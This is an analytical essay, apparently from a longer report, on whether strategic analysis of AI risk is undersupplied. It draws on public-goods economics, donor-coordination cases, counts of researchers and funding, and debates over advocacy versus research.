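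A lone announcement can be worse than none if the charity making it often abandons projects. Suppose each attempt at the report has a 70 per cent chance of success. If one charity announces and the other nine stand down, the group's expected net benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5. With no announcement, it would be about 7.7, because several charities would probably try. The best plan is for three charities to commit, which raises it to 8.2.

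### When one contributor isn't enough

Some strategic work needs several organisations at once. A shared database of forecasts, for instance, is of little use until many groups contribute. The philosopher Donald Regan studied a simple case of this kind, which the online essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* retells. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push or not push. The best result comes if both push, but the result is worth 0 if only one pushes and 6 if neither does. If neither pushes, each is doing the best thing available given what the other does, yet they end up with only 6. *Utilitarianism and co-operation* sets out to resolve the contradiction that such cases seem to create for utilitarians. Regan's remedy was to include a particular way of deciding in what each agent ought to do.

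*Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward 2023) calls a similar situation the altruist's dilemma. A graduate named Henry wants to work for political reform. A charity adviser agrees that the reform would be immensely valuable, but says that it needs a great many people, who are unlikely to join, so Henry should take a well-paid job and donate. His classmates get the same advice and follow it. They were the people who could have made the reform likely, so the advice helps to cause the shortage that the adviser predicted.

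The advice is defensible. Hayward accepts that politics is the better choice for Henry only if others choose it too, and Henry can't know whether they will. A foundation that declines to join a shared research programme because no one else has joined could be in the same position. Declining might be the right decision every year and still be one of the reasons the programme never starts. An unconditional announcement that it was joining would leave the foundation exposed if nobody followed, but a pledge to join once four others have done so carries much less risk.

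### One good report, or several?

A second report is pure waste in the volunteer's dilemma, but whether it is wasted in practice depends on how separate contributions combine. Economists had mostly just added them up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Only the smallest contribution counts towards a weakest-link good, such as a chain in which each person makes one link, while only the largest counts towards a best-shot good. Best-shot goods tend to arise when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it.

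If one organisation spends 110,000 dollars on a question and nine others spend 10,000 each, ordinary addition gives 200,000 dollars of research. The best-shot rule gives 110,000, and the weakest-link rule gives 10,000.

Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be worse under the best-shot rule than when contributions add up. Under the best-shot rule, a contribution adds nothing if somebody else has made a larger one, so each party has more reason to leave the job to another. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people choose one after another and, as expected, found the most free riding with best-shot goods. Charities with the same goal have no motive to free ride on a best-shot good, but they can still waste a lot of money by making ten small efforts where one large effort would have achieved more.

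Some strategic analysis looks like a best-shot good. A list of the government bodies that could regulate AI needs to be compiled only once, and a fuller list makes a shorter one redundant. A crucial consideration also needs to be discovered only once, but no one knows beforehand who will discover it. If each research team has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the missing idea, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of three teams will find it, so it may be worth funding all three even though only one needs to succeed.

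Judgements about priorities are different, because a reader can't check them against the right answer. In the earlier example, a foundation's grant would be worth either +10 or −10, with even odds. A study that gets the sign right 70 per cent of the time is worth 2 units to the foundation. Three such studies with independent errors, combined by majority vote, are right 78 per cent of the time and are together worth 2.84 units.

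Two studies are worth no more than one here. When they disagree, the foundation is back at even odds, and this loss exactly cancels the gain from the cases where they agree. A second study adds value when the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. If the bad outcome were −15, one study would be worth 1.25 and two would be worth about 1.8, because the foundation could make the grant only if both results were favourable.

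Suppose that ten foundations each face the original choice. The first study is worth 20 units to them, and the next two together add about 8.4, an average of 4.2 each. Replication can be worth funding if studies are cheap, but studying a new question is usually a much better use of the money. The 8.4 also depends on the studies' errors being independent. If three teams read the same papers and start from the same assumptions, they could all make the same mistake, and the second and third studies would then add nothing.

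Hirshleifer's best-shot goods are the extreme case of what Cornes (2007) calls better-shot goods. Much strategic analysis seems to fit this broader category, since the best study matters most but weaker ones still add something. Some of the surplus reports in the volunteer's dilemma would then be useful. Authors unaware of each other can't copy each other's conclusions, but they may well take the same obvious approach, and nobody may compare their results. It would be better to choose two teams with different methods and keep them from conferring until both have finished. An organisation announcing a project could say which method it plans to use and invite one other team to try a different one.

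### Goals that overlap only in part

Most organisations fall somewhere between pure self-interest and a fully shared goal. Archetti's formula covers the range, with genetic relatedness playing the part of concern for others. If an organisation gives weight *r* to each other organisation's benefit, then *q* is [c/(b(1 + r(n − 1)))]^(1/(n−1)). For the same ten organisations and the same report:

| Weight on each other organisation's benefit | Chance that nobody writes the report | Average number of reports |
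|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4% | 2.8 |

A little concern for others helps a lot in getting one report written, but does much less to increase the total amount of research. In the spending example, the ten organisations reach only 19 per cent of the best total if they give each other's benefits a weight of 0.1, and 55 per cent if the weight is 0.5.

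Organisations compete for **grants and credit** even when they agree about everything else. Two research teams may both want to reduce the danger from AI and also want the same grant. A team that announces its topic early may lose it to a faster rival, so it keeps quiet, even though an announcement would have prevented duplicate work.

The wish for credit isn't always harmful. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave ten dollars to every member of a group except one, and any of the others could give up a small sum to help that person. Some people volunteered at the first possible moment, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped, while others would help only as a last resort. When helping cost one dollar, the eager people made up an estimated 22 per cent under anonymity and 36 per cent when the experimenters named the donor afterwards. At four dollars,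 the figures were 15 and 19 per cent. So credit may bring volunteers forward, but apparently fewer when helping is expensive. The experiment also charged only one volunteer per group, whereas several research teams eager for credit might all write the report.

**Different moral views** can stop even generous donors from being open with one another. *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2014, describes a donor who planned to give 1 million dollars to SCI, one of GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of 6.3 million dollars, while the donor, who had slightly different values, preferred 8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully used the donor's information, it would have steered a million dollars of other people's money elsewhere, cancelling the effect of the gift and leaving SCI with 6.3 million. If the donor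 had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have received 7.3 million. GiveWell settled on 6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes, partly so that donors would keep sharing their plans.

Close values were not enough in that case, and a shared first choice may not be enough either. *Philanthropic coordination*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who agree on the best charity but not on the second best. Each may fund its own second choice and leave the favourite to the other, so neither funds it. Two foundations could leave a study unfunded in the same way, even if both rank it first.

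**Different forecasts** have a similar effect. An organisation that expects human-level AI within two years has little use for a five-year research programme, even if it has the same values as one that expects to wait twenty. But evidence can narrow a disagreement about dates more easily than one about morals. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that donors with similar values should pool what they know and choose the next-best cause together. If they trusted each other's judgement, they wouldn't mind which of them funded which charity.

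**Commercial interest** is harder to overcome through discussion. An AI company's safety staff may want exactly what the charities want, but their work is funded by investors who expect a return, so the company may still avoid analysis that could count against it.

The premise that each organisation counts mainly its own benefit is therefore roughly true of companies and mostly false of charities whose values and forecasts match. Charities that compete for grants or disagree about what matters fall in between. They may free ride only a little, but they have reasons to hide the plans they would need to share in order to coordinate.

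### The call for a "grand strategy"

*The Missing Piece*, a 2025 essay by Coleman Snell and a co-author, blames poor coordination for much of what is wrong with work on AI risk. It describes "unprecedented investment" in AI safety but says the work doesn't fit together. It compares the field to a set of computers with no operating system, each running its own program, so some work is duplicated and some is never done. The authors want a grand strategy, which they define as a set of strategies that tells each party what to do in every situation it might face. They want people to develop it in public, using software that turns written arguments about AI into diagrams of linked probabilities.

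The diagnosis is plausible, and the volunteer's dilemma predicts duplication in a field with shared goals and poor communication. But the essay offers very little evidence for it. It mentions "millions in funding" without giving a total or a trend, and it names no two organisations that did the same study. A list of projects with their questions and starting dates would help show whether work was duplicated. To separate waste from useful replication, one would also need to know whether the teams used different methods and whether the later study changed anyone's mind.

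Some of the essay's examples don't concern coordination. According to the essay, specialists can't agree on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, which makes coordinated action impossible. People on opposite sides of that question want different things, so they don't need an operating system to stop them from repeating each other's work. AI companies and countries, by the essay's own description, have partly cooperative and partly competitive motives, and an announcement won't make a company give up an advantage over its rivals.

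The essay's historical comparisons are also weaker than they look. It cites the Linux operating system as a case of scattered contributors keeping to a coherent strategy. Bergstrom and colleagues note that more than 12,000 programmers had contributed to Linux without pay, and argue that a project like this survives because enough people want to be the ones who help. If they are right, Linux is evidence for the power of eager volunteers at least as much as for that of a shared plan. The essay also cites the campaign against smallpox, but that campaign had a goal that everyone could recognise when they reached it, and people working on AI risk do not.

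The authors were also seeking funding, including for a year of full-time research, and hoped to build the software themselves. That is a reason to want figures, though it doesn't make the authors wrong. Most of the tools they describe would help people compare beliefs and see where they disagree, which could help with conflicting forecasts. A team that only wants to know whether somebody else has already started the same report could check a shared spreadsheet.

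## How much analysis exists, and how much of it is shared

Whether the world has too little strategic analysis depends on both its benefits and its costs. People who think there is too little usually point out how few researchers do it, but a head count is at best a rough guide to the costs.

### What would prove undersupply

Testing a study against Samuelson's condition requires estimating how much the study is worth to each organisation that would use it. That value depends on how much the organisation has at stake, how likely the study is to change its decision, and how much better the new decision would be.

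Suppose two researchers could spend a year comparing two ways of reducing AI risk, at a cost of 300,000 dollars. Five foundations are each about to give away 20 million dollars, and switching to the better option would make that money 10 per cent more effective. If the study has a 5 per cent chance of making any given foundation switch, it is worth 100,000 dollars to each and 500,000 to all five. That total exceeds the cost, but no foundation would pay for the study alone, so it is undersupplied if nobody does it. The study breaks even at a 3 per cent chance of a switch. At 2 per cent, the total benefit would be 200,000 dollars and the study would not be worth funding.

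This calculation doesn't include the number of researchers in the field. Fifty people could be too many if their reports never change a decision, or far too few if each report improves the grants of several foundations. The calculation also has to use the value of the next study, which will be lower than the value of past studies if the field answered its easiest or most important questions first.

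No one seems to have published such a calculation for AI strategy as a whole. It would be hard to do well, because few people could tell a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision from a 2 per cent one. Funders could estimate the chance by writing down their planned grants before and after reading a study. They would need to do this many times, because even if a study changes a decision 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that the first 20 readings change nothing.

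A research team could also offer a costed proposal to five funders, first separately and then jointly. If each refused to pay the full price but agreed to pay a fifth of it, that would be good evidence of free riding. A funder that wouldn't read the study even if it were free is not free riding when it refuses to pay.

### Counting people

80,000 Hours, a non-profit careers adviser, thinks "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. This is the most recent estimate, and it comes from *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide that was online in July 2026. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

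80,000 Hours also uses a different definition from the one used so far. Its definition of macrostrategy includes looking for new issues, ranking known ones and asking what sort of future to aim for. Some of that is values research in Rozendal and colleagues' scheme. But 80,000 Hours expects macrostrategy to be several steps away from policy, so its definition probably leaves out some strategic analysis that is closer to a decision.

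The guide lists eleven organisations where people might do such work. 80,000 Hours considers Forethought the clearest example. Redwood Research mainly studies how to control and align AI systems, three others give grants, and the new AI strategy team at Rethink Priorities had not yet published anything. 80,000 Hours warns that jobs are scarce and employers very selective, so the small number of researchers doesn't necessarily mean few people want to do the work.

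The estimates below use different definitions, and the first two are little more than informed guesses.

| Group | Date | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing dedicated AI macrostrategy | Mid-2026 | 80,000 Hours' judgement | Dozens |
| People mainly building models that combine separate strategic estimates | Early 2020s | One essayist's judgement | Fewer than 20 |
| Technical AI safety staff | September 2025 | List of organisations, with staff estimated for each | About 600 full-time equivalents |
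| Non-technical AI safety staff | September 2025 | The same method | About 500 full-time equivalents |

The field as a whole has grown quickly since 2022, when the person who made the 2025 count put it at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The non-technical total covers governance, advocacy, forecasting and other research, and has no separate category for strategy.

It can still serve as a rough check on "dozens". Eight of 80,000 Hours' eleven organisations appear in the 2025 lists, with 63 full-time staff between them, or about 6 per cent of the field. Many of those 63 do other work, such as technical research and grantmaking. The count also omits the other three organisations and anyone who does strategic analysis at a university, company or government department not on 80,000 Hours' list. So "dozens" seems about right for the organisations 80,000 Hours has in mind, but the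 number of people who do some strategic analysis as part of another job could be much larger.

The 2025 count contains both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. A researcher at a Berkeley centre said the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on relevant topics. The Berkeley researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing.

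Comparisons with the AI industry make the numbers look even smaller. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Such comparisons are a fair criticism of the industry's priorities, but they don't show whether analysis is undersupplied. When AI companies spend more on chips, a study of which danger comes first may become more valuable, but the number of people needed to write it stays the same.

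The smallest figure in the table comes from the online essay that called for holistic macrostrategy. The essay estimated that hundreds of people worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), but that fewer than 20 were mainly trying to build models that combine the separate estimates.

Funders often learn little from one estimate until they combine it with another. Suppose one team estimates a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within five years, and another finds that a certain research programme would take eight years to produce anything useful. Together, these results imply at least an even chance that the programme would finish too late.

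The figure of 20 may be out of date, though 80,000 Hours points to only a few more recent pieces of this kind. They include the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, the updated model the group released in December 2025, and a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that matches strategies to different levels of political will.

### Counting money

The fullest recent source on funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a public platform for grants. As of its 1 November 2026 update, the bulletin's entries for 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because some of the funders give money to others on the list, two have no figure for 2025, and the largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

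Manifund has no entry for strategic analysis, and Coefficient Giving's published categories don't isolate it either. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, invited strategic analysis alongside technical governance, policy, law and international coordination. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund puts the 2025 figure at $351 million, about $27 million more than Coefficient Giving's public database showed for its entire AI fund that year.

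If 50 people did strategic analysis at a full cost of $200,000 each, the whole field would cost $10 million a year. Two published figures for a single funder differ by more than twice that amount. Manifund's grants database lists $47 million in all-time giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9 per cent of it. These figures therefore can't show whether spending on strategic analysis rose or fell in 2026.

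### Two surveys of what is missing

Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work on AI, and describes his report as a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations. But Dickens says he had only three months, spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis, and quickly narrowed his search to two areas: advocacy about the risk of extinction from AI, and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals.

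Dickens concluded that advocacy is scarcer than research. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Rethink Priorities' summary adds that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is probably less than a tenth of funding for research. Dickens had a strong impression of the imbalance but says he made no serious attempt to measure it.

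Dickens's comparison of policy research with advocacy doesn't show that the world already has enough strategic analysis, because that research is mostly about which policies would be good. A field can have plenty of it without having compared the dangers the policies address. Dickens's own choice of topics required strategic analysis, which he had to do in a hurry. He set aside the welfare of digital minds, the misuse of AI, the gradual loss of human influence and several other problems, some of which he believes have only one person in the world working on them. He writes that this decision deserved much more attention than he gave it.

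Dickens's case for work on animals illustrates how hard it is to infer the value of work from the amount spent on it. He supposes a 20 per cent chance that an AI aligned with human values would still be bad for animals. Work on this problem gets much less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety, and he suggests that cost-effectiveness may vary inversely with the amount invested. He infers that another dollar would do more good there than in AI safety.

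Counting the people or money in an area can show that it is small, but whether it is too small depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls, which nobody has measured. Suppose one problem is a fifth as important as another and gets a twentieth as much money. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, as in the first version of the ten-organisation example, the next dollar does four times as much good on the less important problem as on the other. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the next dollar does about 10 per cent less good there.

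For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

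Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers matched their terms for behavioural problems, such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before models were released.

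A keyword search will miss some relevant papers. For example, a study of chatbots that manipulate their users wouldn't count as behavioural unless its title or abstract contained one of the chosen words. Still, the gaps look too large for missed synonyms to explain all of them.

These results bear only indirectly on strategic analysis. The sample excludes Forethought and similar organisations. The search would also miss a paper on how to divide money between two dangers unless its title or abstract mentioned language models, generative models or a related term. Strauss and colleagues counted only public papers, so a gap could mean that a company did the research but didn't publish it.

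The two surveys also disagree about which work is neglected. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk have drawn attention away from the harms of AI systems already in use. Dickens thinks extinction matters so much more than other harms that advocates should emphasise it. Counting more papers wouldn't settle this, because the surveys differ over which dangers should come first, and that is a question for strategic analysis.

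### Analysis that exists but isn't shared

The 2019 exchange about private Google documents raised a different possibility, that outsiders were missing analysis that already existed. One participant, who had co-written the essay under discussion, wasn't sure how much of the private activity was explicit research and how much was people talking and sharing unstated assumptions.

Another participant pointed out that analysis developed in private can still be published. The two had been discussing *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report in which Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Anyone can read the report, but the participant doubted that any public discussion had led up to it.

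Outsiders lose something different in each case. If the private activity is mostly conversation, there is no report to release, and somebody would still have to do the research. If Drexler's report is typical, outsiders miss the chance to criticise early drafts but eventually get the finished work. The most wasteful case is a finished report that never leaves the organisation. In the earlier example, a study costs 150,000 dollars and is worth 40,000 to each of ten organisations. If one organisation already has it and could prepare it for release for 5,000 dollars, the other nine would gain 360,000. A foundation that didn't know the study existed might pay 150,000 to have it done again.

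Later evidence of private analysis is scattered:

- The essayist who called for holistic macrostrategy thought that some people in AI governance had fairly comprehensive models that hadn't spread through the wider field.
- Dickens expected that important things were happening in AI policy that he didn't know about. He also found it hard to list the groups drafting AI legislation, because drafts often go unpublished.
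- A review of the AI safety field's hiring needs from spring 2026 found little recent public information on governance jobs and relied partly on unpublished data.

Funders probably hold a good deal of the analysis. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research or outreach, and the three expect to give up to $1.3 billion in 2026. A grantmaker who looks for projects has to decide which threats matter most and which parts of a problem deserve money. The resulting grants are often public, but a list of grants seldom shows what the funder compared them with.

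The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Bostrom thought strategic analysis was so valuable because of this kind of uncertainty about sign. The organisations could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and the fund has named only four of them. Other funders considering the same projects would presumably like to know the reasons for those opinions.

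This evidence suggests that some organisations that appear to free ride on published work may have done their own analysis and not published it. It does not show how much private analysis exists or how good it is.

### Why organisations keep it private

Competition gives companies an obvious reason to keep their analysis private. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and add that it has become less of a pure research laboratory since it took on the Gemini product. Strategic analysis can be just as sensitive. A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do next year would help governments and charities prepare, but an AI company's own forecast is also close to a product plan.

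It is also easier to be candid in a private document. A useful comparison of research programmes has to identify the ones that aren't worth their cost, and the people who work on them may be the author's friends or future employers. The author could publish a version without the ranking, but many readers would want the ranking most.

Organisations may also worry about lawsuits and political attacks. Strauss and colleagues describe companies' secrecy about deployed systems as an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition, since detailed records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They propose legal protection for companies that share such data, with access that depends on who is using it. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure.

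A foundation has some of the same worries. If it published a list of the laws it wants passed and the companies it wants to restrain, opponents could quote the list against every group it funds.

Some analysis could also do harm by becoming known. Dickens argues that warnings about the power of superintelligent AI encouraged some people to start AI companies so that they could build it first, and led others to conclude that the United States had to race China. He wants advocates to stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, rather than stay silent.

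One participant in the 2019 exchange went much further, arguing that public strategy work probably does more harm than good because good work reveals hazardous information and bad work creates confusion. The essay's co-author replied that strategy covers more than how to deal with other parties. That seems right. Forethought's article on the order of AI's effects, for example, seems unlikely to help anyone do harm. The co-author wanted a separate place for hazardous material and open discussion of the rest.

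Even well-meant secrecy is risky, because a small group that shares its drafts only among its members can repeat the same mistake for years. The commenter who started the exchange favoured a separate public discussion partly because different settings produce different biases. More funding would do little about hazardous information, since paying for a study doesn't make it safe to publish.

### Who measures the automation of AI research?

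Nearly every strategic plan depends on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. A sharp acceleration could be an early sign of the silent intelligence explosion that Forethought describes. AI companies hold most of the records that would show such an acceleration, and so far the public figures also come from those companies.

Anthropic (September 2026) reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

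Free riding didn't stop either company from producing these results and giving them away. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the companies' records, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Because each company chose its own measure, readers can't tell from the two announcements which company has automated more. It's also unclear which way commercial interest would bias the results, since a high figure may both impress investors and alarm regulators.

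No independent series of the same kind seems to have appeared by early October 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, but that doesn't measure how much research the companies hand over to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is useful outside evidence of what AI agents could do in mid-2026, but a series on how much research the companies have automated would require regular access to their internal records, which no foundation can buy unless a company agrees.

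## Whether more analysis would help

The last premise of the free-rider argument is that more analysis would be worth the resources it would take. Even when a field has few researchers and they keep many of their results private, another study can add little, because it would probably be wrong or because nobody would act differently after reading it.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a foundation has 1 million dollars to give and must choose between two programmes. Programme A is well tested and will do 1 million dollars' worth of good. Programme B is new and has a 40 per cent chance of doing 2 million dollars' worth of good and a 60 per cent chance of doing none. Its expected value is 800,000 dollars, so with no further information the foundation picks A.

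A perfect study would show for certain whether B works. There is a 40% chance that it does, in which case the foundation would switch and gain an extra $1 million. Otherwise, it would stay with A and gain nothing from the study. The study is therefore worth $400,000 on average, and the foundation should never pay more than that for any study of B. Economists call this ceiling the *expected value of perfect information*.

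Real studies make mistakes. If the study is right with probability *p*, whether or not B works, and the foundation follows its advice, the average gain in millions of dollars is:

0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

A study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 200,000 dollars, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing. In the earlier example of a grant that might do good or harm, any study better than a coin toss had some value. A study has to be more accurate here to be worth anything, because the foundation already has a good option. If it trusted a study that was right only half the time, it would lose 100,000 dollars on average.

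Suppose that ten foundations face the same choice, and that B could use all their money equally well. An 80 per cent reliable study would be worth 2 million dollars if they all followed it. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of following it, the study would be worth 100,000 dollars. If none of them would switch, it would be worth nothing to them, even if thousands of other organisations downloaded it without changing their plans.

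### Has detached analysis run out?

A commenter on the 2019 essay on strategy research argued that people working on existential risk had mostly exhausted the strategy research that can be done without data or practical detail. The commenter held this view weakly and knew that respected colleagues disagreed. The commenter also acknowledged that this kind of research had produced some real insights, such as that human activity poses a far greater existential risk than natural disasters do. But places like the Future of Humanity Institute had put a lot of resources into strategy, and if more of it were very valuable, the commenter would have expected to be able to name more useful results from the previous five years.

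The commenter thought that most of the remaining questions were intractable or required close knowledge of a particular context, such as one organisation's internal affairs. If so, useful strategy work would resemble executives debating their company's plans more than Newton working out his mechanics.

Kristoffersson, a co-author of the essay, agreed that useful strategy research needs some data, but thought a fairly small amount could support a lot of valuable work. He added that deciding which data to collect was itself a strategic question, and pointed out that the idea of existential risk reduction had come from research. Another co-author replied that good company strategies draw on research by employees and consultants. Companies can also judge their strategies by their profits, while organisations trying to prevent a catastrophe have no such feedback. The lack of feedback is a reason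 to analyse plans carefully in advance, but it also makes the analysis harder to check.

The commenter noted that the two sides were making different predictions, and that Rozendal and colleagues could prove the sceptics wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped they would, though he said foundational work might take longer. Seven years should be long enough to judge, but neither side defined what would count as valuable. Rozendal and colleagues had also proposed that the marginal value of each type of research depends strongly on how mature the field is. If so, their 2019 case for strategy research may not still hold.

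The commenter would have paid significant sums for other research if the answers could be trusted, and could probably have named between 10 and 100 such projects. Suggestions included better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, and interviews with US officials about how well they understand AI.

Every strategist can use the same dataset, whereas the executives' kind of strategy, like other advice tailored to one client, is something the client has a reason to pay for. So if the commenter is right, the field lacks shared evidence more than shared conclusions. Better evidence would also make later studies more reliable, including those that organisations do privately.

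### Is political will scarcer?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, argues that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. According to the author, governments and companies already know of useful safety measures but don't apply them. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the American AI Action Plan mentions but no law requires.

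The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The estimate is based on two years of meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies, rather than a survey. This may be changing in the United States, where 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control of AI. That number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months.

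The essay's ratio of researchers to advocates, about 3.6 to 1, comes from a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of CAIP, an AI policy group in Washington, who counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The decimals make the count look more precise than it is. Dickens got a similar ratio, three to one, from LinkedIn data, so the imbalance is probably real. However, the ratio describes people working on AI governance in the United States, and many of those researchers presumably study particular policies. It could be a good reason to move some of them into advocacy, but it doesn't show that anybody has done enough work on which dangers come first.

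CeSIA collected 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and searched them for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But a submission could discuss the danger of takeover at length without using that word. A commenter had an AI model check every submission and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised concerns about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute.

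The essay's author replied that loss of control is a broader idea than existential risk. With the help of another AI model, the author reread 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had categorised as AI pursuing its own goals, and found that about nine of them, or 0.6 per cent of all submissions, described an existential danger such as extinction. The author then added caveats to the essay.

The 7 per cent figure is the better measure of whether organisations worry about losing control of AI. It is still low, but submissions show only what organisations chose to write. The essay describes about ten groups that took catastrophic risk seriously in private but named no risk in their joint submission to an international consultation.

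If the essay is right that few people act on what researchers already know, each new study is worth less. In the example with ten foundations, an 80 per cent reliable study was worth 100,000 dollars when each foundation had a 5 per cent chance of following it. Raising the study's reliability to 90 per cent would add 50,000 dollars, while advocacy that doubled each foundation's chance of following it would add 100,000. Advocacy can therefore be the better purchase, depending on what each improvement costs.

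Advocacy can also spread a mistake. If the study is right only half the time, persuading more foundations to follow it makes the result worse. One commenter on the essay thought some campaigns for AI safety tests could do more harm than good if they ignored the possibility that today's tests would not work on future systems that keep learning after release. The author answered that tests and incident reports are how people would find out that current methods were failing.

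The essay also relies on strategic analysis for its estimate of what political will could achieve. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world's effort stays roughly the same, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. In the comments he said he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and the author changed the second figure to 19 per cent. The estimated cut in risk therefore fell from 84 to 58 per cent. That still favours building political will, but such a large change in one researcher's estimate suggests the analysis is far from finished.

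The author still supports further research. The essay lists work worth funding, including research on how to persuade people and on questions that could "flip the strategy's sign", such as whether a takeover by humans using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

Another commenter, a professional policy advocate, described a randomised trial that seems to have the kind of practical value the author wants. Social Change Lab asked about 3,500 people to read about one of eleven possible harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Job loss was the harm people most often brought up on their own, but reading about it was among the least effective ways to make them willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If these results hold up, any campaign could use them to change its message at almost no cost.

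### Leaving questions to later AI systems

Even a reliable study that somebody will act on may not be worth doing yet. Some AI strategy researchers argue that AI will eventually make far more strategic analysis possible than people can do now. Work done today could then be worth much less, unless it informs a decision that people must make before AI can help, or makes that help arrive sooner or work better. They suggest treating the period before this help arrives as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They roughly guess that this is five years away, but think it could be anywhere from one and a half to fifteen.

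They would sort questions along these lines:

| Area | Can wait | Should start now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead to good rules later |
| Concentration of power | Preventing coups that only very advanced AI would make possible | Which checks and balances will stop working as AI does more of society's work |
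| Deals with AI systems | Exactly what a misaligned AI would have to want in order to accept a deal | Whether AI systems capable of making deals will exist before people need to make them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of reports by AI systems about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early choices would be hard to reverse |

They would still do a quick first analysis of the questions that can wait, in case AI doesn't end up helping with them. They also favour early work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. Forethought's question about which transformation comes first is urgent, because the first transformation may happen before AI can answer the question well.

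A commenter on the proposal gave a simple calculation of how much the prospect of help from later AI should reduce spending now. If there is a 50 per cent chance that later AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, work on it now is worth about half as much as it otherwise would be. If the chance is 90 per cent, it is worth about a tenth as much. If returns are logarithmic, the best amount of work falls in the same proportion, so a question with a 50 per cent chance of this happening should get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance.

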